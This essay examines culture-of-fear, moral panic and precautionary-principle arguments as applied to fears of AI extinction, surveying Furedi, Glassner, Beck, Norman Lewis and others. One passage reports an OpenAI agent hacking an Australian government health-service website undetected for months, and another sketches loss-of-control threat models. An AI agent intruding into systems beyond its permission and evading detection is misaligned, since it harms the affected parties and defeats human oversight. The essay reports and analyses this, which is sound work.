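# The culture of fear critique of precaution, applied to AI

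## Moral panic, risk society and precaution

A culture of fear is a society in which people habitually view change with fear, whatever the particular danger. The sociologists Frank Furedi and Barry Glassner and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case that rich modern societies have become something like this. They disagreed about the cause, but all three thought that people in such societies fear too much, and that this leads to lost knowledge, misdirected effort and, less obviously, lost safety. They wrote mostly about crime, chemicals, food and nuclear power. Other writers have since used the same arguments against worry about artificial intelligence (AI), and defenders of that worry have answered them.

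A dispute in September 2026 included most of the positions in this debate. According to the science writer Philip Ball in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, it began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

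Ball calls what followed an odd panic, since people had been issuing the same warning for years, notably Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, describes a moral panic and accuses the industry's own leaders of stoking it shortly before the US midterm elections. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws, with some modification, can deal with whatever threats AI brings.

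The historian Rutger Bregman took the opposite side. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) argued that the people who warned about AI have been right for ten years, while those who called it a hoax or a bubble have been wrong for just as long. On this view, alarm is a reasonable response to a new technological hazard. A good record on how fast AI would improve is some reason to listen to the same people about danger, but the argument has a gap because nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of extinction. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, took a position somewhere between the two sides, arguing that anxiety about AI is rational but that the ten days of public conversation before the essay appeared were "absurd and irresponsible". A person can therefore accept the worry and still think the episode was a panic.

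A third writer, Norman Lewis, rejects the defence that AI is a new hazard and that concern about it is only sensible. *The problem with AI apocalypticism* (Lewis, 2023) appeared three years before the others, just after the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a statement ranking extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Lewis argues that the dark view of AI "has little to do with the technology itself" and comes from an elite that sees machines as agents and humans as passive objects, and that already thinks of climate change and pandemics in the same way. He sees the defence as another symptom of this outlook. Part of the essay has proved wrong, above all the claim that ChatGPT could only regurgitate language. The cultural diagnosis does not depend on that claim, but it would fit equally well whether AI was dangerous or harmless, so it is not evidence for either.

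### Moral panic

The term comes from Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to seaside scuffles between two youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers, in the early 1960s. Cohen thought the reaction far larger than the scuffles and wanted to know how it had grown. A moral panic, in the sense that has come down from this work, is an episode in which people treat a group or condition as a threat to a society's values, with alarm out of proportion to the harm. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, divides Cohen's account into six steps:

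1. A condition, an episode, a person or a group comes to look like a threat to the society's values and interests.
2. The mass media portray it in stereotypes.
3. Editors, bishops, politicians and other respectable people take up the defence.
4. Accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies.
5. The authorities work out a way of coping or, more often, fall back on one.
6. The condition disappears, drops out of sight, or gets worse and becomes more visible.

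Cohen did not think the sequence was inevitable, because events can stop or divert it. The people who are blamed are the folk devils, in this case the Mods and Rockers, whose names came to stand for trouble. Panics also have lasting effects. After the seaside fights, the authorities toughened a drugs law that was already planned and introduced another on criminal damage. Cohen thought these measures were as much ritual as remedy.

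In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda replaced the sequence with a checklist of five criteria, which Critcher sets out. There must be heightened *concern* about a group's conduct, which researchers can track through polls, press coverage and lobbying. There must be *hostility* towards the group as an enemy of respectable society. A fair part of society must share a *consensus* that the threat is real, serious and caused by the group. The alarm must show *disproportion*, exceeding what the objective harm would justify. It must also show *volatility*, flaring up suddenly and dying down just as fast.

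Disproportion is the most important criterion for a moral panic, as Goode and Ben-Yehuda said. It is also the hardest to establish, because an observer needs an estimate of the danger that does not come from the people who are alarmed. Such an estimate sometimes exists, as it did for missing children, who can be counted. American campaigners of the early 1980s claimed that 1.5 million children disappeared or were abducted every year, and two federal laws followed, in 1982 and 1984. From 1985, as Critcher relates, the media attacked the inflated claims and attention to the issue declined. Human extinction has no annual figure against which to check Hubinger's 10 per cent, so a critic who calls that estimate disproportionate needs a rival estimate and a reason to prefer it.

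Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thought the checklist left out two things Cohen had seen: the moral soul-searching that goes with a panic, and the habit of treating the offence as a symptom of wider decay, so that people say "it's not just this" and list further complaints. Garland also observed that "moral panic" had become a stock phrase for deflating other people's concerns in public argument. Using the phrase this way proves less than it seems to, because people can panic about something that really is dangerous. In Garland's account, the problem behind a panic may be serious, trivial or imaginary, and the ritual child abuse scare of the early 1990s in Britain belongs to a different class from a panic about street robbery.

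AI fits the moral panic template awkwardly on one point, hostility. Garland lists marginal outsiders among the usual ingredients of a panic, but the obvious candidates for folk devil here are the heads of AI companies, who are rich, well connected and among the loudest of those giving the warning. Hammer treats this as the scandal. It is at least a difference from the Mods and Rockers, who did not join in the warnings about themselves.

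Some critics avoid the difficulty by using a looser term, "technopanic", which does not require a folk devil. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the term to AI. Thierer had earlier defined it as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. This definition does not require the response to be disproportionate either, so a well-founded alarm would count as a technopanic if it were intense enough.

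### Risk society

Defenders of worry about AI can draw on a different sociology. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986, soon after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, and the English translation followed in 1992. Politics in a risk society centres on dangers created by its own technology and industry, whereas earlier politics centred on who gets the wealth. The book's first chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (Beck, 1992), defines risk as "a systematic way of dealing with hazards and insecurities" that modernization has brought about.

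Beck accepted that danger was old but argued that it had changed. Columbus took personal risks, whereas radioactive waste threatens people who never chose the risk, including some not yet born. Medieval cities were filthy because they lacked hygienic technology, and anybody could smell the filth, but radiation and toxins in food come from industry's success and nobody can sense them. People therefore learn about such dangers from scientists, lawyers and journalists, and Beck granted that this leaves the dangers "particularly open to social definition and construction". Both sides in the AI dispute can use that sentence, one to explain why people should listen to experts and the other to explain how experts can exaggerate a threat.

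The British sociologist Anthony Giddens distinguished between external and manufactured risks. External risks, such as floods and earthquakes, come from nature. Manufactured risks come from human knowledge and technology, so more knowledge can create more of them. Giddens was more optimistic about risk than Beck and considered active risk-taking a core part of an innovative economy. Any danger from AI is a manufactured risk, but the size of that danger remains an open question. Manufactured risk is also a lasting condition, whereas a panic is temporary.

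### The precautionary principle

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is the best-known rule for deciding whether to act on a new danger when the science is unsettled. Governments adopted the declaration in 1992 at the United Nations conference on environment and development in Rio de Janeiro. Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

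The rule is modestly worded. It applies only above a threshold of harm, mentions cost, and asks states to apply precaution "according to their capabilities". It also concerns the environment, so anyone who applies it to AI is arguing by analogy. It expresses the weak version of the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Under this rule, a government that wanted to require safety tests for a new AI system would not have to wait for proof that such systems cause disasters, but it would not be obliged to choose that or any other particular measure.

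Under the strong version, whoever wants to introduce a technology must first show that it is safe. A group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists moved toward this version in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. For AI, the strong version would mean that a developer could not release a system, or perhaps even train it, without convincingly demonstrating that it is safe. This is far more demanding than the weak version, because nobody can show by reasoning alone that a new technology will do no harm, and some of the evidence comes only from use. In much of the debate over precaution, critics attack the strong version while defenders argue for the weak one.

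The sociologist Steve Fuller connected the precautionary principle to AI fairly early, in a 2016 essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He granted that Bostrom did not want to stop AI research, but wrote that talk of "existential risk" had led some observers to wonder whether a halt would be wiser. He added that such talk had also turned the principle from a rule in environmental and health policy into a general view of the world.

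### Three accounts of too much fear

The phrase "culture of fear" had a harsher meaning before critics of precaution adopted it. In *State and Opposition in Military Brazil* (1985), Maria Helena Moreira Alves used it to describe how the Brazilian military regime's censorship and repression of its opponents after 1964 left people silent, isolated and convinced that every channel of opposition had closed. Furedi's *Culture of Fear* (1997) and Glassner's *The Culture of Fear* (1999) gave the phrase its present sense, in which no government has to intend the fear.

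Furedi blames a loss of confidence in knowledge and in people's capacity to use it. He argues that a society that sees its members as vulnerable will treat each new uncertainty as a threat, almost regardless of the technology involved.

Glassner blames the politicians, journalists, campaigners and businesses who win votes, audiences, donations or customers by frightening people. He argues that Americans end up afraid of the wrong things, while larger but duller problems such as poverty get too little attention.

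In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky criticizes rules that forbid people to try anything until they have a guarantee against error. He argues that societies become safer largely by making mistakes they can survive and learning from them, so such rules can reduce safety as well as wealth.

Critics of AI worry seldom distinguish the three arguments. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a short commentary by James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (no connection to Norman Lewis), comes close to using all of them. It attributes the fear of AI partly to lost faith that democratic societies can manage change, which resembles Furedi's argument. It says companies and commentators play on a taste for apocalypse to gain attention, which could be Glassner's. It also warns that if the resulting norms become law, they will stifle economies and hurt the poor more than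 elites, which is partly Wildavsky's complaint. These claims need separate evidence, since a company may profit from a fear that is also correct, and a bad rule may respond to a real danger.

### Which AI worries

"AI worry" covers at least four different things, and an argument that works against one can miss the next.

The first is extinction or loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and nobody can stop them. This is Coxon's worry and the main target of the charge of panic. It is also the most open to worst-case reasoning, because there are no past cases to count. James A. Lewis places it among failed alarms about famine, overpopulation and peak oil, and concludes that it is unfounded.

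Misuse is a separate matter because a person is responsible. Parra-Orlandoni (2026), in *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between*, notes that Anthropic's policy framework lists biological misuse and cyberattack as catastrophic threats alongside loss of control and automated AI research, and addresses all four with requirements for testing, disclosure, independent evaluation and enforcement. INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All* adds deepfakes, misinformation campaigns and autonomous weapons. Lind's reliance on existing law is most plausible for misuse, because courts already deal with fraudsters and hackers. It is weaker against loss of control, because prosecution would come only after the damage, which the courts themselves might not survive.

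Critics of fears about jobs and inequality can draw on history. Fears that machines will destroy work go back to the Luddites of the early nineteenth century, and James A. Lewis maintains that events have refuted them every time. He is generalising from many cases, which critics of extinction fears cannot do. The generalisation could still fail if AI replaces labour more broadly than earlier machines did.

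The last group is everyday harm, much of which has already arrived. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to data centers and the use of AI in war, and objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from these harms while executives get very rich. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, makes a similar complaint about the neglect of economic and social disruption. Both argue, much as Glassner does, that a dramatic fear crowds out duller ones, and both call for more worry about AI, but of a different kind.

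## Furedi on worst-case thinking

Frank Furedi cares less about which dangers people pick than about how they reason once somebody has proposed one. *Culture of Fear* (2002), the revised edition of his 1997 book, began as an attempt to explain why society kept panicking over some food, drug or technical process. Furedi then noticed that fears about strangers, lovers and children's safety had much the same structure, and concluded that they came from the culture rather than from the separate hazards. He complained that experts had moved on from risks to "theoretical risks", which are endless because anything can happen in theory. For example, scholars at a science festival in Glasgow had discussed whether a particle from an atom-smashing experiment could sink to the centre of the Earth and eat the planet from the inside.

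Two of the health scares that Furedi discusses turned out differently. In 1998 the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield used a study of 12 cases to suggest that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine could cause autism. A study of some 1.8 million children in Finland found no link, yet many parents still avoided the vaccine, and only 85 per cent of British children were getting it when Furedi wrote. In this case the evidence against the fear was strong, and the fear did harm.

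The other scare concerned blood clots on long flights. A doctor at a hospital near Heathrow counted 30 deaths from clots in three years among people who had come straight from the airport, and used this to estimate 2,000 deaths nationally. Furedi called the link speculation, because with so many passengers a few would have collapsed anyway. In 2007 the World Health Organization reported that journeys of four hours or more roughly double the risk of a clot, though only to about one in 6,000. The effect was real, though the headlines had overstated it, and Furedi had been too quick to dismiss it for lack of proof.

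His evidence for a general trend is weaker. A search of British newspapers for the phrase "at risk" found 2,037 uses in 1994 and 18,003 in 2000. Some of that rise could come from a search that covered more newspapers, and the phrase's appearance in print doesn't show that readers were afraid. In a 2007 essay for the online magazine spiked, *The only thing we have to fear is the ‘culture of fear’*, Furedi accepted that the evidence did not show people feeling more fear, or more intense fear, than earlier generations. He now claimed only that fear had become the frame through which people interpret all sorts of experience, which is a more careful claim but harder to check.

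### From the unknown to the worst case

Furedi set out the reasoning most fully in a 2009 *Erasmus Law Review* article, *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*. Possibilistic thinking means judging a danger by the worst that could happen, without weighing how likely it is. Furedi thinks societies adopt it in steps, each of which makes the next look reasonable.

Furedi's account of worst-case thinking starts with a change in how people regard the future. The future has always held unknowns, and some societies found that exciting, as did the European sailors who set out for unknown lands and the space travellers of the 1960s. The newer idea is that the worst dangers are unknowable, so studying them would not help. Furedi finds this idea in Ulrich Beck, the theorist of the risk society, who wrote in 2003 that decisions about atomic energy, genetics, nanotechnology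 and computer science unleash unforeseeable, uncontrollable and even "incommunicable" consequences.

Probabilities are no use for threats that nobody can foresee, because nobody can calculate their odds. Furedi objects that a risk without a probability is no longer a risk, and that intuition replaces calculation. Instead of asking how likely a disaster is, people ask what could possibly go wrong, and the answer is always "everything". They then assume the worst case, and soon treat what could happen as what probably will.

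Evidence then no longer reassures anyone. In a 2006 discussion paper, Greenpeace complained that risk assessors treat "absence of evidence" of harm as "evidence of absence". Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, had used nearly the same words in February 2002, when asked whether he had evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. Furedi argues that this reasoning turns ignorance into a reason to act, and even lets people treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the enemy has hidden the threat well.

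The slogan is sometimes right, and a calculation with invented numbers shows when. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that a country has hidden weapons, and sends inspectors who would find them 80 per cent of the time if they existed. If the inspectors find nothing, the official should lower the chance from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. But if the inspectors were so hampered that they would find real weapons only 10 per cent of the time, finding nothing should lower it only to about 47 per cent. How far the official should lower the estimate depends on how likely the search was to find weapons if they existed. Officials who never ask how good the search was hold a belief that no evidence can change, as Furedi says. Critics who are reassured by a poor search err the other way, by giving too much weight to its failure to find anything.

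The last step is powerlessness. People have to understand a problem before they can deal with it, so a public that is repeatedly told its gravest dangers are beyond understanding will feel helpless. In the spiked essay, Furedi traced a similar change in the word "vulnerable". People used to be described as vulnerable *to* something, such as poverty, but from the late 1980s writers and officials increasingly spoke of "the vulnerable", as if weakness were a fixed trait. According to the Australian Book Review, Furedi's later book *How Fear Works* suggests that the ultimate cause is a loss of faith in science and Enlightenment values.

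Furedi calls a person or body that promotes fears to win attention, money or influence a fear entrepreneur. His examples include the consultants who sold protection against the millennium bug and campaigners on child safety and global warming. Fear entrepreneurs are secondary in his theory, however. The sociologist David Altheide holds that those who stand to benefit from fear manipulate it, but Furedi thinks this overstates the role of self-interest. Ball describes AI extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed, which would make the industry a fear entrepreneur. Furedi would still ask why so many people were ready to believe the story.

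### Knowledge as danger, and the Iraq war

Furedi objects that Beck and Anthony Giddens both count knowledge among the sources of danger. Giddens wrote that "the very growth of knowledge" had created many of today's uncertainties, and Beck wrote that danger used to come from ignorance but now comes from knowledge. Furedi sees an "implicit preference of ignorance over knowledge" in this view and compares it to the way nineteenth-century conservatives embraced prejudice.

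This is unfair to Beck and Giddens. A person can say that nuclear physics made reactor accidents possible without wishing that physicists had stayed ignorant. Beck relied on scientists to detect radiation that people can't sense, and Giddens wanted an economy that takes risks. Furedi is more persuasive about what a precautionary society asks of its scientists. He writes that such a society gives knowledge "an essentially defensive role", in which research should not run ahead of public opinion and the case for pursuing knowledge for its own sake carries less conviction.

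Furedi argues that precaution can make governments reckless. If the worst case is intolerable and proof will come too late, striking first can look like the careful choice. President George W. Bush said in October 2002 that America could not wait for "the final proof", which might be a mushroom cloud, and that it had every reason to assume the worst. Furedi cites the scholars Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener, who compared another of the Bush administration's warnings about waiting too long with a remark by Margot Wallström, then the European Union's environment commissioner. Wallström had said that people who smell smoke do not wait until the house is burning down. Both speakers argue directly from the size of a threat to the need for action. Stern concluded that the precautionary approach to Iraq had made the world more dangerous and more uncertain.

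The example is a better argument against one-sided precaution than against precaution itself. Bush imagined the worst that could follow from waiting but gave less attention to the worst that could follow from invading. Worst-case thinking about both would not have clearly favored either choice. Furedi also describes the precautionary principle as the rule that it is "always better to err on the side of caution". That is much stronger than the Rio declaration's wording, which covers only threats of serious harm and cost-effective measures against them.

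The theory is also loose about what it can explain. In the same article, Furedi blames precautionary culture for armies' reluctance to lose soldiers, and for a siege in which armed police stood outside a London home for 15 days until the hostage escaped unaided. He reconciles this with the invasion of Iraq by saying that the aggression was itself anxious and defensive. That may be true, but if precautionary culture can explain both an invasion and a reluctance to lose soldiers, it could explain almost any policy, unless Furedi can say beforehand which response fear will produce.

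### Two invented hazards

Two hazards with invented numbers show the difference between judging a risk by its probability and judging it by its worst case. Hazard A has a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people. Hazard B has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives the expected deaths, the average toll if the same situation were repeated many times.

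| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Hazard B, low estimate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| Hazard B, high estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

On the low estimate, A ranks first if we account for probability, because its expected deaths are ten times higher. B ranks first under worst-case thinking, because 10 million deaths are worse than 1,000. This example shows Furedi's contrast clearly. He is right here, because if the two hazards cost the same to reduce, a government that spent everything on B would leave people to die from A.

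Now suppose the experts disagree about B, and some put its chance as high as one in a thousand. Its expected deaths then range from 10 to 10,000, so either hazard could rank higher. The two tie when B's chance is one in 100,000, well inside the disputed range. Even someone who is 99 per cent sure of the low estimate, and gives the high one the remaining 1 per cent, would calculate about 110 expected deaths for B, slightly more than for A.

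So a person can put B first without ignoring probability. Furedi could fairly reply that this helps fear entrepreneurs, who need only supply an alarming figure that nobody can quite dismiss. The best protection is to ask what evidence supports each estimate and to look for more. The ranking alone does not settle policy. If a cheap measure would halve A and nothing affordable would reduce B, the money should go to A even on the higher estimate.

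The American sociologist Lee Clarke openly defends worst-case thinking in *Worst Cases* (2006), which Furedi quotes at length. Clarke agrees that it is possibilistic and differs from the modern approach to risk, but believes today's dangers require it, because nuclear accidents and global warming can harm people far away and societies are increasingly exposed to global disasters. He objects to the usual method because "if we imagine the future in terms of probabilities, then risks look safe". In the example, an official who sees only the figure 10 beside Hazard B may never ask what 10 million deaths would involve, or whether anyone has a plan.

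Furedi answers that it is simplistic to say probability makes the future look safe, and Hazard A supports him, since its probability puts it at the top. But part of Clarke's case still holds. Clarke wants officials to prepare for overwhelming events, and values the precautionary principle for making them think about unexpected interactions and unintended consequences. A hospital can rehearse for a catastrophe without believing that one is coming. Imagining the worst is a good way to discover a danger, and the same people can then ask how likely it is. Furedi's objection is strong when the imagined case alone decides the policy.

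Fear of extinction from AI mostly resembles the disputed version of Hazard B. New Humanist magazine collected some estimates of the risk in its winter 2025 edition. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the danger is less likely than an asteroid strike, at well below 1 per cent. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that superintelligence, if achieved, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years. Geoffrey Hinton gives 10 per cent within 30 years if governments do not regulate AI strongly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives 10 to 25 per cent for AI going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so they do not form a single range, but the people who gave them did consider likelihood.

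Furedi could say that these estimates are intuitions in numerical form, and New Humanist refers to statistics that people pluck "from the ether". The objection has some merit, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to work out a rate. But it applies equally to LeCun's figure and Hinton's, so it favours neither. People who state a number at least commit to something they can revise when evidence arrives, whereas people who only ask "what if" never have to. Furedi's contrast still works against those who argue from possibility alone, but it doesn't help anyone decide which estimate to believe, which is most of the dispute about AI.

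The lesson of Iraq applies better to AI. New Humanist warns that fear of AI could lead democracies to resort to emergency powers, and reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has suggested American airstrikes on rogue data centres if international regulation fails. Yudkowsky is not a possibilistic thinker in Furedi's sense, because he maintains that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. But bombing another country's data centre also has a worst case, which a government would have to weigh.

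### The argument reaches AI

No statement by Furedi about AI has been found. Spiked's page *Frank Furedi* lists 14 of his articles from February to June 2026, on subjects that include Ukraine, populism and the supposed addictiveness of Instagram, and none has AI in its title. Others have applied the culture of fear critique to AI. An early example is Woudhuysen's *The robots are not taking over* (2014), which spiked published in response to Stephen Hawking's fears about AI.

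Kenan Malik, a columnist for the *Observer*, made a related argument without mentioning Furedi. In *The need for an intelligent debate about artificial intelligence*, Malik (2018) wrote that apocalyptic fears of AI do not lend themselves to rational debate, because people either believe in such a future or do not, as with the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. He preferred to discuss a report by 26 researchers on malicious uses of AI that were already possible or would be within five years. In one of its scenarios, a cleaning robot enters Germany's finance ministry, recognises the minister's face and detonates a bomb. Malik replied that a person could do the same in a building where nobody checks for explosives, so the problem is security. He responded to the concern about fake videos by pointing out that Photoshop had existed for 30 years, and he blamed the spread of fake news on a fragmented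 society in which people accept any story that suits them.

Malik asks how a threat would come about and compares it with what has happened before, which is close to the method Furedi recommends. Governments panicked about terrorists with dirty bombs, for example, while terrorists drove cars into crowds. The method is weaker when a technology changes the scale of an old problem. A fake that anyone can make in a minute will turn up far more often than one that takes a skilled editor a day, even if viewers are no more gullible than before.

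Malik also worried that, to make AI safe, people might accept more state surveillance or let a few institutions keep research findings to themselves. In *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*, Malik (2024) used the name "Egbert manoeuvre" for insisting that a technology is so dangerous that a select few must control it, beyond democratic pressure. Egbert is a king in H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which a benign dictatorship takes over after an atomic war. Malik's main example is OpenAI, whose chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, justified keeping its model's workings secret by saying that malicious people could use them to do harm. Fear can protect a company from scrutiny in this way, but it can also lead the public to demand inspections.

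Norman Lewis is closer to Furedi. He is a visiting research fellow at MCC Brussels, the think tank that Furedi heads. In his 2023 essay on AI apocalypticism, he warns of a "culture of low expectations", which echoes *Risk-taking and the Morality of Low Expectation*, the subtitle of Furedi's book. Lewis accuses people who fear AI of technological determinism, the belief that technology alone decides how society develops. He thinks the doomsayers have forgotten that people adopt technologies and adapt them to their own needs.

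Lewis supports the diagnosis by comparing Vasily Grossman with Hinton. In *Life and Fate* (1959), a novel about the Second World War, Grossman imagined an electronic machine that would write poems and feel pity for a sick puppy. Hinton, who has lived in easier times, asks people to imagine something as far above them in intelligence as they are above a frog. Lewis infers that the gloom comes from a low opinion of human beings. However, one novelist is a small sample, and Lewis himself mentions Karel Čapek and Fritz Lang, who imagined murderous or tyrannical robots in the 1920s, though he calls them exceptions. He also asks why a superhuman intelligence would want to destroy anyone. The usual answer, which New Humanist summarises, is that it could do so without hatred, because a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and remove obstacles, and people could be both.

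Lewis's view of what AI can do is out of date. In 2023 he thought ChatGPT could only regurgitate language. His essay in *Five Critical Essays on AI* (Williams, McCullagh and colleagues, 2025) went further, calling superintelligence a "fantasy" and claiming that AI cannot go beyond its training data or produce new insights. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that nobody had proved before, so the proofs cannot have been in the training data. Lewis may still be right that these systems have no inner life, but that would offer little protection. A program that can find a new proof without understanding it might also find a new way to break into a computer network without understanding what it is doing.

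His argument about human agency does not depend on the machines being weak. In the 2025 essay, Lewis calls belief in superintelligence a form of "secular fatalism" because people who accept that machines are destined to overtake them give up responsibility for shaping the world. This description fits people who say that nobody can stop the technology. It fits poorly with the scientists and executives who signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a temporary halt in training AI systems, since they would have had no reason to ask for a halt if they thought humanity was powerless.

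In spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), Lewis applied the argument to a real incident. An OpenAI agent, a program that carries out complex tasks with little supervision, had hacked an Australian government health-service website and gone undetected for months. Lewis accepted that the breach was serious but denied that AI was escaping human control. The agent worked from human instructions, so he blamed human stupidity, and possibly poor engineering and weak website security. He also objected to the word "goals", which suggests that a machine has purposes, and preferred "success conditions", which engineers specify.

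Lewis is right that a company that releases an agent should answer for what it does, and loose talk about what the machine wanted can help the company avoid this. But people can be responsible for something they do not control, as the owners of a badly built dam are responsible for a flood they cannot stop. A hack that nobody noticed for months is hard to describe as under human control, whoever gave the first instruction. The new vocabulary does not remove the worry either. People who fear loss of control expect engineers to specify a success condition and the system to meet it in a way the engineers neither foresaw nor wanted. If the responsibility is human, as Lewis insists, then the people who build these systems have to test for such failures beforehand and hold a system back when they cannot rule them out, which is what many of the people he criticises are asking for.

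## Glassner on who gains from fear

Barry Glassner treats the people who sell fear as its cause, whereas Furedi treats them as a symptom of the culture. Curled Up's review of *The Culture of Fear* quotes Glassner's short answer to why Americans fear the wrong things: "immense power and money await those who tap into our moral insecurities". In an interview with the news site BuzzFlash, he extended the usual list of politicians, journalists and campaigners to include companies that market antibacterial soap and estate agents with houses to sell in gated communities.

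His clearest case is road rage, which opens the first chapter of *The Culture of Fear* (Glassner, 2018), whose text dates from the 1999 edition. In 1996 the ABC programme *20/20* called road rage "a growing American danger", and Oprah Winfrey devoted a show to it the following year. Both programmes began with experiences familiar to every driver, such as a honk or a dirty look, and moved quickly to shootings. In 1998 a front-page story in the *Los Angeles Times* described the Pacific Northwest as plagued by road rage. The story reported only after 22 paragraphs that road rage had killed five people there in five years.

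Most of the statistics came from one study by the American Automobile Association (AAA), which reporters cited for a rise of more than 50 per cent in violent incidents since 1990. The AAA counted 1,129 nationwide in 1990 and 1,800 in 1996. About 250,000 people died on American roads between 1990 and 1997, and the AAA attributed 218 of those deaths to angry drivers, fewer than one in a thousand.

Even the reported rise in road rage is doubtful, because the AAA took its counts from newspaper, police and insurance reports, and more incidents were called road rage once the term became popular. In 1998, for example, Los Angeles police and reporters applied the label to a fatal crash because witnesses had seen the driver tailgating a van moments before she drove the wrong way up a freeway exit ramp.

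Reporters also wanted an expert, and many used Arnold Nerenberg, a psychologist but not a researcher, who called himself "America's road-rage therapist". He told them that road rage was a contagious mental disorder that more than half of Americans had at some point in their lives. When *People* magazine asked him whether anything had changed in twenty years, he said that more drivers were carrying loaded guns. Most of the coverage ignored guns, although the AAA had found that offenders often used them.

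Glassner concluded that talking about small dangers mostly helps people avoid facing the big ones. He is also a magician, and he calls this misdirection, in which the audience watches one hand while the other hides the coin. He had first guessed that people used small dangers as a way into problems too big to face all at once, so that worry about guns in cars might lead to action on guns.

Drunk driving was the main danger that road rage drew attention away from. Glassner compares about 17,000 deaths from drunk driving with 200 from road rage, a ratio of 85 to one. This understates his case, because the 200 deaths cover the whole period from 1990. The 17,000 must be a single year's deaths, since close to half of all fatal crashes involved alcohol. Road rage killed about 30 people a year, so the ratio is more than 500 to one.

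Encouraged by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, journalists covered drunk driving well during the 1980s, and alcohol-related road deaths fell by 31 per cent between 1982 and 1995. By the mid-1990s the group was struggling to get attention, and the death rate then stopped falling. The timing fits Glassner's argument but does not prove it, because deaths might have levelled off anyway once most states had brought in the checkpoints and tougher laws that were easiest to pass.

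### Interests rather than culture

Glassner can tell the drunk driving story as a success, because he thinks alarm about a large and neglected danger can save lives. Furedi could not easily do so, because the story is about frightening people. Glassner told BuzzFlash that people with legitimate fears should be cautious and protect themselves, and that he objected only to exaggerated fears that organisations promote for their own benefit. To spot such fears, he suggests checking whether somebody has presented isolated incidents as a trend, and then asking how probable the danger is.

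Glassner and Furedi also disagree about how far profit explains fear. In *The market in fear* (2005), Furedi used the millennium bug to support his view that culture matters more than profit. Larry Seltzer, a computer industry commentator, thought that consulting fees explained much of the exaggeration, but added that many experienced people with no financial interest had "deeply believed it was a real problem". Profit can't easily explain why those people believed it. But it is hard to explain from Furedi's account why one fear catches on and another does not, which Glassner can often do by asking who paid for the publicity.

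In the same essay Furedi mocked opponents of George W. Bush who condemned the politics of fear and then said how much Bush scared them. Glassner's 2018 edition is open to the same complaint. In *Twenty Years in a Culture of Fear*, a review for Contexts, the sociologist Daniel Harrison observed that Glassner now mainly tells readers to fear Donald Trump and presents guns as the most pressing social problem of the time. Harrison also found the book short on theory because Glassner lists the tricks of fear-mongering without explaining why they work so well.

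A more serious problem is that Glassner's method depends on good counts, because a low count is reassuring only if somebody would have counted the cases. In *the future of stupid fears*, an admiring summary of the book, Alexander points out that Glassner treated the 1990s stories about paedophile priests as overblown. Later evidence established that the abuse was real and widespread. Reporters had a handful of vivid cases and no reliable rate, as they also do when somebody is inflating a scare. But the rate was missing partly because victims had kept silent and the Church had kept secrets.

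Death counts can also go out of date. Glassner told BuzzFlash that 42,900 Americans died in motor accidents in 2001, while terrorists killed 3,547 people worldwide. Comparing those counts is a sensible way to decide whether to guard against terrorism or road accidents, because next year's car crashes will be much like this year's. It would be a poor guide to any danger that was growing quickly or might arrive all at once.

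### The inverted panic

Glassner's sellers of fear usually profit from something other than the danger itself, such as a television programme or a metal detector. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that the people who spread fear of AI also make the product. They see this as inverting Cohen's moral panic, in which respectable outsiders condemn a marginal group. In the AI panic, the loudest warnings of catastrophe come from the chief executives, chief scientists and big investors of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The folk devil is an imaginary, all-powerful version of the companies' own software rather than a group of people.

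Luccioni and LaCroix think the companies gain from saying their product could destroy civilisation, because this implies that it is extraordinarily powerful and therefore valuable. The executives who say this also ask for huge investment, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so they can build the technology before China does.

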